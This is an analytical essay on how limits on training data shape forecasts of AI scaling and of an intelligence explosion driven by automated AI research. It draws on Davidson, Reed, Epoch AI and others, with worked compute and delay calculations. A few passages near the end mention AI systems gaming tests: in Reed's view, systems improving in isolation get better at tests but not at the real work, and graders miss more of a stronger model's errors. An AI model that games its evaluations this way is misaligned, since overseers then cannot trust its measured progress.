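The automated laboratory offers mixed evidence that AI can do this. In the first three rounds, another language model scored GPT-5's designs, but some of the best recipes came from designs with low scores. Results kept improving in the next two rounds, when nobody scored the designs. Access to earlier research may have helped more. Results improved sharply in the fourth round, after Smith and colleagues gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. They also improved the DNA and the cell extract around then, so it is unclear how much the earlier research contributed. Still, GPT-5 had suggested several of the ingredients that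 mattered in that paper before it was given the paper, so existing knowledge can probably replace some trials.

### Recording people at work

Davidson suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear head cameras to capture skills that nobody has written down. After four months, AI systems would have about 330 years of experience to learn from (1,000 × 4 ÷ 12 = 333).

At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 670,000 hours of recordings. Developers already work with datasets of roughly this size. *Teleoperation Data Is The Wrong Unit Of Scale for Physical AI* reports that the company Generalist AI trained its GEN-1 robot model on about 500,000 hours of data from wearable devices. Assuming workers received an extra $10 an hour for being recorded, one job would cost $6.7 million and 1,000 jobs would cost $6.7 billion. A large AI company could afford that but would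 have to recruit a million people.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that recording would be so quick. In an interview with Transformer, he used the example of every employee of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC wearing a camera, narrating the job and answering the AI's questions. He suspects that developers would need months of recordings to begin, that the first round wouldn't work, and that learning to use the new kind of data would take more time. Such delays could add up to several years.

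Davidson and Reed both expect months of recording, but they disagree about how well AI systems would learn from it. Davidson assumes AI systems will by then have invented learning methods at least as sample-efficient as a person's. Since people become competent with far less than 333 years of experience, even messy recordings should be enough. Reed expects developers to still be working out how to learn from such recordings, so they would need several rounds instead of one. Three rounds, each with four months of recording and four of training, would take two years. If only the training method had failed, though, developers could try again with the old recordings instead of waiting for new ones.

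Current methods fit Reed's assumption better, since they need far more data than people do and work poorly with unstructured recordings. The success with human video somewhat favours Davidson, because it shows that developers can make recordings useful with enough processing. But teaching robots to handle objects is a much narrower problem than running a chip factory.

Another difficulty is that much of what skilled workers know never appears in words or on a screen. *Training AI will take longer than you think* (Wyclif's Dust, 2025) argues that this knowledge may not carry over well from one job to another, or even between town planners in different cities. It therefore predicts that AI systems will master fields one at a time. Davidson accepts that skills specific to a single role would take longer to learn, because an AI would have to learn them from the one person who does the job.

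The 333 years of recordings are also less useful than they appear, because no single recording covers more than four months. If a factory manager makes a decision whose results take two years to appear, the recording doesn't show whether it was right. Filming people at different stages of similar projects would help, but it wouldn't show how a particular decision turned out. Recordings of any length also mostly show human-level work.

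### Data that companies won't share

Most of this work happens inside companies, which may refuse to share it. A company's private data can give it an advantage over its rivals. If an AI developer trains a general model on that data, the rivals can use the model too. Davidson notes that AI firms now attract business customers by promising never to train on the customers' data.

He suggests two kinds of deal. In the first, the developer buys the data for more than the company expects to earn in future profits, perhaps paying in its own shares. This could benefit both sides if an AI trained on the data were useful across the whole economy. If the company expects $1 billion in profits and the data are worth $3 billion to the developer, any price in between would leave both better off. But the company's managers may prefer to keep running their business, or hold out for a larger share of the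 $3 billion.

In the second, the developer trains a separate model on the company's data, and only that company can use it. Davidson finds this more convincing because the company keeps its advantage. The company would still have to trust the developer to honour the agreement. Employees may resist training their replacements, and the law may restrict the use of customers' data. Davidson thinks competition would weaken these objections, since a company would find it hard to keep refusing after a rival had adopted AI.

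Developers already sell a limited version of the second deal. OpenAI lets customers train its models on their own tasks, but in January 2026 SemiAnalysis considered the service unstable and too expensive for most customers. Start-ups offered similar services for about a fifth of the price, often at a loss. SemiAnalysis expects more partnerships with drug companies, which have large private datasets but struggle to attract machine-learning specialists.

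Exclusive deals protect each company's data but slow learning overall. Ten rival manufacturers might each pay for a model to learn much the same lessons, while the developer's general model learns nothing from any of their data.

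## What data limits do to forecasts of scaling

Many forecasts of AI progress extend the trend in training compute, which has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Forecasters can treat data as a limit on the useful size of a training run, or as a cost that leaves less money for compute. Most published forecasts include the limit and estimate when training runs will reach it.

### From a data limit to a date

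The date depends on the compute of the largest training run today (C₀), the compute at which the data run out (C₁), and the factor g by which compute grows each year:

years left = ln(C₁/C₀) ÷ ln g

In September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run was about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Villalobos and colleagues expect public text to run out at about 5×10²⁸ FLOP, which is a hundred times more. At fivefold growth a year, this gives

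ln 100 ÷ ln 5 = 4.61 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 2.9 years

or around mid-2028, the same year as their own median.

C₁ depends on the amount of text available. If there are D tokens and a model with N parameters trains on r tokens per parameter, then N = D/r, and C = 6ND gives C₁ = 6D²/r. Because C₁ grows with the square of D, doubling the text allows a run four times as large. If training compute grows fivefold a year, runs reach that larger limit only about ten months after the original one.

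The table shows how the date moves when one assumption changes. Each row starts from 5×10²⁶ FLOP in September 2025.

| Assumption | Total compute when text runs out (FLOP) | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5×10²⁸ | Mid-2028 |
| Compute grows fourfold a year | 5×10²⁸ | Early 2029 |
| Fivefold overtraining | 6×10²⁷ | Spring 2027 |
| Only two useful passes over 100 trillion tokens | 1.2×10²⁸ | Late 2027 |
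| Twenty useful passes, 150 tokens per parameter | 1.6×10²⁹ | Spring 2029 |
| Half of training compute goes to RL | 1×10²⁹ | Early 2029 |
| The same, but pretraining then only doubles each year | Depends on RL | 2033 |

The best number of tokens per parameter is uncertain even without deliberate overtraining. The rule of 20 comes from experiments of up to about 3×10²¹ FLOP, so applying it at 5×10²⁸ FLOP means extrapolating by a factor of more than ten million. *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* (2024) compares later experiments by several developers. For a run of about 4×10²⁵ FLOP, DeepSeek's results imply a best ratio of 12, Meta's imply 41, and those of the AI company Imbue imply 154. At a ratio of 200, the text would run out in early 2027. But deviating from the best ratio seems to matter less in larger runs, so a developer could probably use somewhat less text without much harm.

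The row with twenty passes also comes from this post. Its hypothetical run would need 15 million Nvidia B200 chips for six months, at a cost of about $800 billion. Newer chips would lower the cost, but a developer might well run out of money before it ran out of text. The row with two passes is based on Tramel's statement that practitioners see harm in mixture-of-experts models when they make more than two passes over the text.

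Small models reach the data limit first because training them on many tokens takes relatively little compute. Training a model with 9 billion parameters on 60 passes over 100 trillion tokens would take about 3×10²⁶ FLOP, less than the largest training run of 2025. Developers can partly avoid the limit through distillation, in which the small model learns from a larger model's predictions for each token. In Google's Gemma 2, distillation seemed to halve the number of tokens needed for similar performance.

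The shift to reinforcement learning (RL) can do the most to postpone the date when human text runs out, because RL uses little of it. However, RL needs tasks and verifiers instead, and the calculation of that date leaves them out.

### How published forecasts treat data

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each possible bottleneck would allow.

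| Bottleneck | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 1×10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Text, images and video | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Unavoidable delays in the computation | 3×10³⁰ to 1×10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, with power the most likely constraint. But the low end of its estimate for what data would allow is less than a third of that, so data could still run out first. With text alone, the limit was 8×10²⁸ FLOP, which the growth trend in training compute would reach in about five years.

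The study excluded synthetic data from these figures but estimated how much compute generating such data would take. Suppose a developer uses an existing model to write the training data for a new one with ten times the training compute. To make the data good enough, the old model reasons step by step, using ten times its normal compute per token, or about 20 operations for each of its parameters (10 × 2). Under the Chinchilla rule, the new model has √10, or 3.2, times as many parameters, so training on a token takes about 19 operations per parameter of the old model (6 × 3.2). Writing the data therefore takes about as much compute as training on them, which doubles the total compared with training alone. Epoch AI called this estimate very speculative because no one had yet shown that the method worked in pretraining a frontier model.

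A year later, in *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI expected compute to keep growing four- to fivefold a year and reach about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. Epoch AI still thought human text might run out by then, but concluded that data as a whole would not if either synthetic data or images and video proved useful enough. The newer forecast thus relies partly on synthetic data, which the older one had left out as too uncertain. Epoch AI also argued that compute limits progress more than data does, because developers can increasingly use compute to make data.

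The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of research on general-purpose AI, cites forecasts that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without reaching hard limits in energy, chips or data. Starting from 5×10²⁶ FLOP, that would be about 6×10²⁸, just past the point where public text runs out. The report also calculates that continued fivefold annual growth would mean about 3,000 times as much compute by 2030, or 1.5×10³⁰ FLOP from the same starting point, which is well beyond what Epoch AI thought likely. So even if the 125-fold forecast is evidence that data are plentiful, it doesn't show that there would be enough for the faster trend.

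The report says experts disagree about whether a shortage of high-quality data will force developers to change their methods. It counts synthetic data as one kind of training data but does not treat it as a settled solution to such a shortage. Its scenarios for 2030 range from a plateau to rapid acceleration, and it finds little agreement on which is most likely.

Toby Ord is more pessimistic. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expected "appreciable slowing" from 2027. His forecast does not depend on an estimate of how much text exists. He had already argued that gains from larger pretraining runs had stalled and that RL was becoming too expensive to replace them. He estimates that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times more RL compute. For Grok 4, that would require five years of the world's electricity production.

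In RL, the model generates its own training data, so Ord's argument is partly a forecast that such data will become too expensive. Ord assumes that the returns on RL will stay as they were for o1 and o3. Epoch AI thinks these returns have probably improved since then, largely because developers now have better and more varied tasks. If so, better data could postpone the slowdown that Ord expects.

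Later publications have not settled the matter. Constantin (2026) writes in *Stanford AI100 report* that the latest report from Stanford's hundred-year study of AI finds that scaling is hitting limits. The Living Library describes a concern, raised in Stanford's AI Index 2026, that high-quality human text could run out between 2026 and 2032 and that synthetic data cannot yet fully replace it in pretraining. Villalobos and colleagues gave the same range in 2024, so the AI Index dates are probably not independent evidence.

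### What the capability trend shows

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, rose by about 14 to 15 points a year from 2024 into September 2026. This is evidence against the prediction that a shortage of text would cause an obvious slowdown by then, which the 2022 estimate of high-quality text might have suggested. It is weak evidence for or against the later forecasts, most of which put the shortage in 2027 or later.

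Steady progress does not show that a lack of data had no effect. Developers were also buying more computing power, improving their algorithms and paying for new tasks, and we cannot observe how the same developers would have done with more good text. If extra text would have raised progress from 15 to 20 points a year, the index would still show a steady 15.

The index may also give too much weight to skills for which data are plentiful. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, developers commonly pay thousands to millions of dollars for training data that look almost identical to benchmark questions. Benchmarks need tasks with clear scoring, and tasks that a computer can score are also good sources of training data. Benchmark scores could therefore rise quickly while a lack of data slows progress in other work.

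Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives some evidence of a gap between forecasts and performance on real work. It compares extrapolations from METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. A lack of suitable training data is only one possible reason for the gap.

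Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a similar result from November 2026. Epoch AI gave tasks from its own work to six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its index. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Pretraining loss would be a more direct test, since scaling laws predict it. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI has published how its pretraining perplexity improved over time and called on other developers to do the same. OpenAI proposed the measure as a way to pace AI development, but it could also show whether text is becoming scarce. To separate the effect of data from that of larger models and better algorithms, researchers would also need to know how many distinct tokens each model was trained on.

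### Would better environments speed up progress?

In September 2025, Greenblatt disagreed with people who expect progress to jump once developers replace the poor environments they have so far used to scale up RL. He expected environments to improve a lot, but thought better environments had already driven a substantial part of the previous year's progress. A long-running trend consists of many such advances, each of which may feel like a breakthrough to the people working on it. Without them, progress would have fallen below the trend.

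Developers have only recently started taking environments seriously. Greenblatt argues that this shift would push progress above the trend only if environments were a much better investment than the projects they replaced. The people and money must come from those projects, most of which he says were probably almost as useful, and he saw little public evidence that environments were much better. He also did not expect a sudden jump from AI systems building their own environments, since he thought they would take over that work gradually.

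A commenter on his post, Vladimir Nesov, suggested that the gains might take time. Anthropic needed about a year and a half to match OpenAI's early chatbots, and Google needed longer, so he didn't expect developers to get RL working well until 2026 or 2027.

The index's steady rise since then fits Greenblatt's view better than it fits a sudden jump, though it cannot isolate the effect of environments. He does not rule out a breakthrough, and he counts perhaps two in the past 20 years that clearly broke the trend in AI progress.

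Greenblatt's argument also implies that progress could slow. If the trend already includes yearly improvements in training data, anyone who extends it assumes that those improvements will continue. A developer that could only maintain its present supply of tasks would fall below the trend, even if its computing grew as planned. He also suspects that methods for making data carry over to later models less well than other advances do, so developers may have to keep reinventing them.

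### Turning a price into a delay

A forecast can also treat data as an expense. If data take a share s of a fixed budget, the developer has only 1 − s of the money left for computing. The resulting delay is the time that compute takes to grow back:

delay = −ln(1 − s) ÷ ln g

| Share of budget spent on data | Delay at fivefold growth |
|---|---|
| 5% | 12 days |
| 20% | 2 months |
| 50% | 5 months |
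| 90% | 17 months |
| 99% | 34 months |

Greenblatt thought a developer could reasonably spend 5% of its money on environments, which would delay it by less than two weeks. The 50% row matches Epoch AI's estimate that synthetic data would double the compute needed for a model. The last row is close to AlphaGo Zero, for which DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute to generate games as to train the network.

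This delay stays the same from one model to the next. If data take half the budget every year, compute is always half of what it would have been, but it still grows fivefold a year. A model due in January arrives in June, and each later model is also five months late.

Five months is probably too long an estimate of the delay from halving compute, because algorithms also improve. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If compute also grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows about 12.5-fold, which shortens the delay to just over three months. Greenblatt's rule of thumb, that a fourfold gain in effective compute is worth about half a year of progress, gives three months. Some of this reduction would disappear if less compute also slowed research on algorithms.

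### When the delay grows

The delay keeps growing if the cost of data rises faster than the budget. For example, if data take 10% of the budget in the first year, and their cost then grows sixfold a year while the budget grows fourfold, their share of the budget rises by half each year. It reaches 51% after four years and 76% after five. The delay grows from less than a month in the first year to five months after four years and eleven months after five. After six years, the data would cost more than the whole budget, so the developer would have to settle for less data or worse data well before then.

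Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If total budgets grow at the same rates and the amount of data grows 2.5-fold a year, as training datasets have recently, the average price of data could rise by up to 60% a year at Anthropic (4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6) and 20% at OpenAI (3 ÷ 2.5 = 1.2) without lengthening the delay.

It is unclear whether prices will rise that fast. Data of a fixed difficulty get cheaper as models improve, but developers then need harder examples, which may depend on scarce experts or slow experiments. This calculation does not apply if money cannot relieve the shortage, because the delay then depends on how long the experiments take.

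Budgets may also grow more slowly. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts the combined capital spending of Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft at $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 118% in a year. Analysts expect well over $1 trillion in 2027. All of these companies except Microsoft now invest more than their operations bring in, so further growth depends on outside investors. If AI developers' budgets grew at the same rate, about 2.2-fold a year, a 2.5-fold annual increase in the amount of data would make spending on data grow faster than budgets, even at constant prices.

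### When more computing is worth less

These delays assume that a developer can always get enough data to make good use of its compute. But data and compute are complements, so a shortage of one makes more of the other less valuable. The table uses the scaling law from the first section to show how large this effect could be. It starts with a model that has the best balance of parameters and text, then increases compute fivefold a year. "Avoidable error" is the part of the loss that more parameters or text could remove. In the fixed-text column, the developer gets no more text and uses all the extra compute for a larger model.

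| Years after text stops growing | Avoidable error left, with enough text | Avoidable error left, with fixed text | Delay caused by fixed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 81% | 2 months |
| 2 | 61% | 70% | 7 months |
| 3 | 48% | 64% | 14 months |
| 4 | 37% | 60% | 23 months |

A data shortage would therefore be hard to notice in its first year, when a larger model makes up for most of the missing text. By the fourth year, a fivefold increase in compute achieves only about a third of what it would with enough text. About 55% of the avoidable error remains however much compute the developer adds.

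Spending half the budget on data delays a developer by five months. Going without new text causes a delay of only two months in the first year, so data at that price would not be worth buying. That delay passes five months during the second year, and a developer that can buy enough good data for half its budget then comes out ahead. After four years, it would be five months behind schedule instead of 23. Scarce data can therefore justify a very high price, because the computing given up to buy it would not have achieved much without it.

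The fixed-text column is deliberately extreme, since developers can also repeat text, rewrite it and move compute to RL. The scaling law describes how well a model predicts human writing, so these delays may not apply to skills that a model learns from superhuman data. Forecasters would need a similar law for RL tasks, with separate terms for the number of tasks, their quality and the compute spent on each.

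## What data limits do to forecasts of AI automating its own research

Some forecasters expect AI progress to speed up sharply once AI systems can do AI research on their own. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates an over 60% chance that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved by the end of 2028. Each successor might then be better at AI research than the last, and so produce the next one sooner. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for the case where AI systems become dramatically more capable through better software alone, so progress doesn't have to wait for new chips.

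An intelligence explosion of this kind would leave little time to collect data. Tom Davidson's September 2026 essay for Forethought considers how a lack of data might affect the automation of AI research, the explosion, and the later spread of AI to other work. He thinks a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of research. Once the explosion has begun, he would be surprised if data problems made it take more than twice as long, and he doesn't expect them to stop it from accelerating.

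### Why an explosion may not need more data

AI progress so far has depended on training datasets that grow severalfold a year. They could hardly grow much faster, which is an objection to forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Davidson replies that these forecasts extrapolate software progress, which means getting the same capability from less compute and less data. A much larger dataset would be of little use anyway, because hardware stays roughly constant in this scenario and training the same model on ten times the data takes ten times the compute (C = 6ND, where C is compute, N is parameters and D is training tokens). Researchers would need many more experiments, but they could run them on the same data.

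This reply works only if software progress reduces the amount of data needed for training, and the evidence is mixed. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated that better image-classification algorithms had mostly reduced the need for compute, not data. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a 2024 study of language models that argued the opposite. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in the last few years. If better algorithms save only compute, a developer with a fixed dataset faces the same diminishing returns as one that keeps enlarging its model without adding new text.

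### Better data and new techniques

Even if the amount of data can stay the same, its quality has to keep rising, and during an intelligence explosion it would have to exceed the best that people can produce. Developers could then no longer buy better examples from people, the way OpenAI reportedly did when it paid over 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Davidson expects progress to slow at that point, but says the effect is probably small if software progress hasn't slowed in fields where data are already near the human limit.

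Davidson also considers the more favourable possibility that data quality may have been getting harder to improve for years as it approached the ceiling. The historical trend would then already include the slowdown, and progress above the ceiling could be faster than one would expect from the trend. He leans towards the less favourable possibility because finding good data and constructing it seem to him quite different tasks.

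His other concern is what he calls the "paradigm tax". He expects AI systems to match human researchers overall while still needing far more examples to learn anything new. They would make up for this with speed, large numbers of copies, and the vast literature on current techniques. But they would then invent new techniques, perhaps including a replacement for the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. No textbooks, tutorials or code would exist for these techniques, so the AI systems might fall back below human level at AI research.

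A few write-ups by the AI would not be enough to teach the next model, which would need many varied examples. Writing ten billion tokens of these would cost only $150,000 at $15 per million tokens. Making sure they are right could be much harder, because an inventor may not understand an invention well. Davidson notes that physicists now understand general relativity far better than Einstein did in 1917.

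Developers could reduce the tax by improving sample efficiency, synthetic data, or models' ability to learn from what they read while working. They could also skip promising techniques that are too hard to teach, but this would slow progress too. Davidson describes the tax in one part of the essay as about the same size for every new technique, and in another as disappearing once models learn well enough to need no human writing. Neither version would stop progress from accelerating, but the tax could grow for a while because each generation of AI would depend on more techniques that people had never written about.

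### When a handicap stops acceleration

Davidson illustrates his central claim with an intelligence explosion that would take 4 months to go from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. Data problems might lengthen these steps to 6 months and 1.5 months, but the second would still be four times as fast as the first.

This is correct for any constant handicap. Suppose the first step takes a year, and each later step takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. However many steps there are, the total approaches

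1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 3.3 years

Suppose that, without data limits, the first step of AI progress would take one year and each later step would take 0.7 times as long as the one before. If data limits make every step take 1.5 times as long, the steps still get shorter and their total approaches 5 years. But if the slowdown factor grows 1.5-fold with each step, each step takes 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times as long as the last, and progress stops accelerating.

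| Handicap | First step | Fifth step | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 3 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.5-fold at every step | 18 months | 4 months | 5 years |
| Starts at 1.5, grows 1.2-fold per step | 18 months | 9 months | 9.4 years |
| Starts at 1.5, grows 1.5-fold per step up to the fifth, then stays constant | 18 months | 22 months | 12.5 years |
| Starts at 1.5, grows 1.5-fold per step without end | 18 months | 22 months | No limit |

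In the third row, progress speeds up at every step, but the whole process takes 2.8 times as long as it would without the handicap. Davidson could therefore be right about acceleration but wrong about the factor of two, which he presents as a judgement and does not derive.

The stronger the initial acceleration, the faster the handicap must grow to stop it. In Davidson's example, the second step takes a quarter as long as the first, so the handicap would have to more than quadruple between them. If each step took 5% less time than the last, growth of just over 5% per step would be enough.

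The handicap is easier to estimate when hardware is fixed, because compute spent on making data can't be used for experiments. Davidson roughly assumes that research labour accounts for half of progress and compute for the other half, so ten times the labour would speed up software progress about threefold (10^0.5 ≈ 3.2). On the same assumption, if a share s of the experimental compute goes to making data, each step takes 1 ÷ √(1 − s) times as long. That is 1.4 times as long at 50%, twice as long at 75%, and 3.2 times as long at 90%. Data could therefore take up to three-quarters of this compute without exceeding Davidson's limit of two. In the 0.7 case, acceleration would end only if the compute left for experiments roughly halved at every step. A developer could hardly sustain that for long, and would presumably accept worse data first.

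### Whether the handicap is likely to grow

Go is the best evidence that the handicap stays constant. AlphaGo Zero's games cost no more to produce or to score when its play was far above the human-quality ceiling than when it was just above it. Some AI research is similar, because a computer can measure whether a change makes a program faster or lets a small model reach a given loss sooner.

Language models have followed a less favourable pattern. Their rollouts have grown longer, and harder tasks need stricter verifiers, yet graders miss more of a stronger model's errors. Human experts could check some of the work early in an intelligence explosion, but Davidson expects them to become obsolete later. The most reliable checkers might therefore be unavailable when errors are hardest to find.

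Other evidence suggests that data limits will delay the automation of AI research less. The cost of achieving a result of fixed difficulty falls quickly, and graders improve along with the models they grade. Developers have also been paying for harder tasks for some time, so the trend that forecasters extrapolate already includes part of the growth in cost. Only growth beyond that would delay automation further than they predict.

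A constant handicap seems plausible where a computer can measure the result, and a growing one where progress depends on research judgement. AI research involves both kinds of work, which could cause what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose two parts of the training process each account for half of its cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part became free, the total cost would only halve, and further progress would depend on the other part. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with tasks that are easy to verify, such as making models run faster, than with designing new kinds of network.

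Being able to check results cheaply does not guarantee steady progress either. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and its returns declined much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are only weak evidence about what better agents could do.

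### Better data inside measured algorithmic progress

The forecasts of an explosion may also start from the wrong trend, because estimates of algorithmic progress can include gains from better data. Researchers usually make these estimates by measuring how much models have improved, subtracting what the growth in compute explains, and attributing the rest to better algorithms. For example, if a developer filters out bad web pages and its next model needs less compute to reach the same score, the gain counts as algorithmic progress.

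Estimates of this remainder vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which the compute needed for a given result in pretraining fell threefold a year. For all stages of training together, they cite one estimate of 3.5-fold a year and another of tenfold, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

Better data may account for much of algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues from experience in the field that few purely algorithmic changes of the previous three years had a large effect. He names RL on checkable answers and mid-training as the main exceptions, and notes that both depend heavily on datasets. Patel agrees that data have driven most of the progress. He argues that open models would trail further behind if training settings and design details mattered most, because rivals can copy data from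 a model's output but can't copy those. This is some evidence for his view, but techniques also spread when researchers publish papers or change jobs.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay on Patel's website, tests the idea by training small models. It warns that better data may matter less for large models, which have enough spare capacity to learn from good text even when it is mixed with a lot of bad text. It also notes that much research on model design has removed obstacles to training larger models. Small experiments would probably understate the value of that work.

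*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* separates data-related gains from general improvements in algorithms, and counts distillation as a data-related gain. This matters for an intelligence explosion because distillation can produce a large measured saving in compute without improving the best model.

Other gains may depend on growing compute. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the efficiency gains in pretraining over the last decade came from innovations that work better at larger scale. Such innovations would contribute less to an explosion on fixed hardware. Davidson accepts that this could "very plausibly block" an explosion, but he classes it as a shortage of compute, not data.

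### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues combine these effects into a test of whether progress would keep accelerating without more people or hardware. In their simplest calibrated version, it would if

return to research × gain in research effort × gain in capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort are each estimated to have grown about threefold a year, so the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1. The gain in research effort is the proportional increase from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The gain in capability is the number of index points gained by making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient, estimated at 6.5. The condition therefore holds if each index point raises research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

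Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain has been about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and Claude's score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Spread evenly over those points, a fourfold gain is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, which would make the true average lower. But they also think the gain per point is rising, so the condition might hold soon.

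A data shortage could change this calculation by lowering the return to research. Suppose half of the measured growth in efficiency came from using human-quality data, and nothing replaces that data once it runs out. The return to research then falls from 1 to 0.5, and the required gain doubles to about 31% per point. Davidson reasons similarly about compute, saying that halving the pace of algorithmic progress would halve the return to research and could prevent an explosion.

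Losing a source of past gains is a more serious problem than a constant slowdown. If better data takes 1.5 times as long to make at every step, greater research effort still yields proportionally as much as before, but it yields less if a source of past gains runs out. Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on AI systems being able to make better data as steadily as people once collected it, even if each improvement takes longer.

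Cunningham and colleagues leave open how much data limits would slow the automation of AI research. They list dependence on data among the best arguments against acceleration, and note that filtering pretraining text seems to give a one-time gain. But they think AI systems may be able to produce more of the data used in later training, partly by helping to design RL environments. They also found very few estimates of what developers spend on data. A developer's growing revenue could also pay for more data, although this feedback takes longer than improving software.

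### Getting as far as automated research

An intelligence explosion can begin only after AI systems have learned to do AI research. Davidson says there is plenty of data on how to write code but much less on research taste, which includes judging which experiments are worth running. If RL on one kind of task continues to help only a little with others, developers may have to create data for most parts of the work, perhaps by recording researchers' screens or building many environments.

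Tom Reed told Transformer that AI research also includes coordinating dozens of projects and running computing clusters the size of small cities. Much of the knowledge this work requires exists only in people's heads. He suspects that automated researchers will be especially weak at inventing new paradigms, though Davidson expects them to do this during the explosion.

AI research has an important advantage over other fields because the developers do this work themselves. They can see where an AI fails, ask a colleague to demonstrate the task, and test the next version on real projects. People could also keep doing the parts for which little data exists. Research could still speed up greatly, but this would fall short of Clark's forecast of research with no human involved. Davidson thinks that AI systems working alone could get around their weak points with constant testing and a lot of extra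 computation, though this would slow them down considerably.

One reader, replying to Davidson in Forethought's newsletter, questions whether this would be enough. The reader argues that research taste must change as the field does, so researchers have to learn it from the few examples each new development provides. The reader therefore sees a good chance that no explosion can start until AI systems are roughly as sample-efficient as people. Patel raises a similar question about the developers' plan, as he understands it, to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. He leaves the answer to a later essay, but criticises both people who dismiss any speed-up and people who assume it leads straight to superintelligence.

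More evidence could narrow this disagreement. A reader commenting on Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* suggests studying the tasks that AI would have to automate, including how many examples exist of people doing them. A developer could start by studying the tasks its own staff do.

### From AI research to other work

Success at AI research would not by itself teach a model accountancy or surgery. Davidson expects the automated researchers to close this gap by inventing a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. He admits that a network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero used the same algorithm to learn both games. The Transformer was similarly designed for text and now also works for images, sound and robots. Human learning evolved for life on the savannah, but people also use it to learn string theory.

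Unlike evolution, AI developers could also test for transfer directly, by developing a learning method on mathematics and programming and then seeing how quickly it learns *World of Warcraft*, specialised accounting software or an old government computer system. Davidson thinks a method that copes with such different digital tasks will probably cope with physical ones too. He guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the intelligence explosion.

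His examples show that a method can work in many fields, but most of them don't show that it needs little data in each. AlphaZero had to play tens of millions of matches to learn each game. Of his examples, only human learning both transfers widely and needs little data, so the argument depends on AI systems finding a comparable way to learn.

The main argument of *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) is that better sample efficiency doesn't help if the relevant data don't exist. For example, the web contains a lot of advice about raising money from investors, but hardly any step-by-step records of someone doing it. Programming is the main exception, since published code is the work itself. Reed also expects AI systems that improve in isolation to get better at tests but not at the work the tests represent. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a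 good one when it becomes a target.

Reed guesses that without the internet, models would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to learn to program as well as they do. At $150 an hour, ten billion hours would cost $1.5 trillion. He thinks most other skills have no comparable source of data today. But the comparison assumes that models will keep learning as inefficiently as they do now, and Davidson expects them to become more efficient.

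It is also hard to check whether an AI has improved. Reed says project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass automatic grading. An AI that had never run a restaurant would be even less able to tell whether its successor was better at running one. Some of the necessary information doesn't exist yet, because customers reveal what they want only by choosing between real products. For the same reason, Reed doubts that AI systems in a data centre could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without real problems to test them on.

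These arguments are strongest against an intelligence explosion that takes place entirely inside a data centre. Davidson's plan for other work does involve contact with the economy, including recordings of people in each job and deals with companies for their private data. Davidson and Reed disagree mostly about how long that contact must last. Davidson's view seems more plausible for jobs that many people already do, where a recording can supply what the web lacks, and Reed's for choices whose results take years to appear or that depend on how customers and rivals respond.

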